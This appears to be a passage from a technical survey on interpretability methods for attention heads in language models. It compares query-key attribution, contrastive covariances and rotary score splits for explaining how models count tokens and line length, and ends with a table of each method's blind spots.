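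The same method gave Gurnee and colleagues their first clue to how Haiku detects the end of a line. Their graph connected the previous newline to features that predict a new one. For the attention heads behind these connections, the most important key feature indicated that the previous line was 40–60 characters long, and the most important query feature indicated that the current line had reached 35–50. The heads were comparing two lengths, which a graph with fixed attention would not have revealed. Several such features were often active together, so the researchers suspected that each set divided up a continuous curve, which led them to the geometry described earlier.

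Query-key attribution worked here because the model had already computed both lengths and stored them in the residual stream. Using it to explain the preceding step would be harder. In that step, Haiku's first-layer heads shift their attention away from the newline after a certain number of tokens. The shift depends on how far away the newline is, and in a model with rotary encoding this distance enters through the rotation. Gurnee and colleagues studied these heads by plotting their average attention against the number of tokens since the newline.

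Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encoding brings in positional information from outside the residual stream, though they expect the method can be extended to cover it. They also leave position out of the Aunt Sally example. If a text mentioned two aunts, the model would probably need to favour the more recent one, and features for names alone might not explain that choice.

Another gap is that query-key attribution explains attention scores but not the weights the softmax computes from them. In the four-apple counter, every score is zero. Adding a fifth apple changes no score, but it reduces the start token's share of the attention from 1/5 to 1/6. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores of all competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to identify which ones matter. Here those tokens would be easy to overlook because each has a score of zero.

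### Other explanations of attention

It is also possible to find the relevant directions without a dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, used prompts that list nine objects in lettered boxes and ask which box holds one of them. For heads that attend to the right box, they averaged the product of query and key over boxes in the same place as the requested object, and subtracted the average over the other boxes:

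$$\Delta C=\mathbb E\big[qk^\top\mid\text{same place}\big]-\mathbb E\big[qk^\top\mid\text{different place}\big].$$

The head compares places along the main directions of this matrix. A similar contrast isolates the object's name. In Llama 3.1 8B, place usually took up two or three dimensions and the name nine or ten. Swapping either component between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention from one box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it.

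Lee and colleagues can then divide each attention score into a part from place in the list, a part from the name and a remainder. Reporting the remainder shows how much of the score the other two parts leave unexplained. But the method requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Place also tends to rise with token position, so the "place" directions could partly encode distance.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, likewise look for the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads in GPT-2 Small with simple rules. It assumes that what attracts a head's attention is correlated with what the head copies, but notes that this need not be true. Haiku's counting heads are probably an exception,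 because distance from the newline affects where they attend, while token length affects what they write.

A head can also behave differently on other kinds of text, as Haiku's counting heads did when they attended to "@@". HeadVis, a 2026 tool from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, helps researchers check for this by displaying a head's attention over a broad range of text alongside the features that contribute to that attention.

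### Splitting attention into position and content

If attention scores could be divided into a positional part and a content part, a researcher could see directly how much position matters. With position vectors added at the input, the algebra is simple. Ignoring normalisation and scaling, and writing $W$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$, the score in the first layer is

$$(e_i+p_i)^\top W(e_j+p_j)=e_i^\top We_j+e_i^\top Wp_j+p_i^\top We_j+p_i^\top Wp_j.$$

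The first term depends only on the tokens and the last only on their positions. *Geometry without Position* (2026) uses this expansion for image models and argues that, under common assumptions, the two mixed terms tend to be smaller than the purely positional one.

The softmax turns sums of scores into products of weights, so Gibson could write GPT-2 Small's attention as a positional factor times a content factor. If position alone gives two tokens weights in the ratio 3:1 and content alone gives them 1:2, the combined ratio is 3:2, so their shares are 60% and 40%. But Gibson needed an approximation even in the first layer, because normalisation rescales each token vector and position vector together. In later layers, the residual stream is no longer a known token vector plus a known position vector.

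Rotary encoding offers no position vector to separate, and it mixes distance with content, as discussed earlier. To study the positional effect, *LLM Biases* (2026) uses a simplified score instead. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the exact score by subtracting what it would be at zero distance. With $R_\Delta$ for the rotation at distance $\Delta$,

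$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K x_j=x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j+x_i^\top W_Q^\top(R_\Delta-I)W_K x_j.$$

The first term doesn't change with distance, and the second vanishes if the rotation has no effect, but the second term still depends on the words. Take one pair of coordinates that turns by 1 radian per token. Suppose a query's score is $\cos(\Delta-1)$ for one word and $\cos(\Delta-2)$ for another, because their starting angles differ. When both words are two tokens back ($\Delta=2$), the positional term is 0 for the first and about 1.42 for the second.

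Bento uses the split to measure how sensitive a head could be to position. The measure, $\rho$, compares the size of the two matrices over a range of distances and requires only the model's weights. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads that continue repeated text tended to have a low $\rho$, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. A head that tallies apples by their identity might also have a low $\rho$. According to Bento, $\rho$ measures capacity and not use, so a high value doesn't show that a head relies on position in a particular prompt.

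Bento also stretched the rotary positions in Mistral 7B, either in all heads or only in the half with the highest $\rho$. On short texts, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 7.63 to 19.37 with all heads changed and to 12.92 with half changed. Changing fewer heads would normally do less damage, so this result is weak evidence about $\rho$ without a comparison to a different half of the heads.

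Some models rotate only some of the coordinates in each query and key, which makes the attention score easier to split. *Tucker Attention* (2026) explains that in DeepSeek's version, the score is exactly the sum of an unrotated part and a rotated part. The paper calls these parts semantic and positional, but the rotated part also depends on what the tokens are.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies such a split to a head that helps predict closing brackets. Of the head's 256 coordinates, 64 are rotated and the other 192 are not. The head attended most strongly to the matching opening bracket in 17.57% of cases with all coordinates, 15.27% with only the unrotated ones, and 0.041% with only the rotated ones. The researchers also replaced the matching bracket's key with one for a different type of bracket at the same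 position, which reduced the average attention to that position from 0.183 to 0.063. Since the position didn't change, the drop must come from the key's content.

Unrotated coordinates can still carry positions that earlier layers have computed, such as a bracket's depth or its place in a list, so such results do not show that position hardly matters. If Haiku had a head of this kind, it could compare the character count with the line width entirely in the unrotated part. A split of this sort separates the rotary encoding from everything else, including other positional representations and counts.

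### Which method misses what

Each method has a different blind spot for counting:

| Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Circuit search with summed scores | Connections with opposite effects at different tokens |
| Position-aware circuit search | Opposite effects within one span, and length signals when both prompts are equally long |
| Features labelled from their top texts | Features that respond to a range of positions |
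| Attribution graph with fixed attention | Whatever determines where a head attends |
| Query-key attribution | Distance that enters through a rotation, and competition in the softmax |
| Split of rotary attention scores | Positions and counts that earlier layers have computed |

The even-attention counter is the hardest case because its scores never change and its length signal comes entirely from the softmax. A feature dictionary trained on the layer's output could still pick up this signal if the researcher plots the features against list length. To find the signal's source, the researcher would then have to add or delete tokens and watch how the start token's share of the attention changes.
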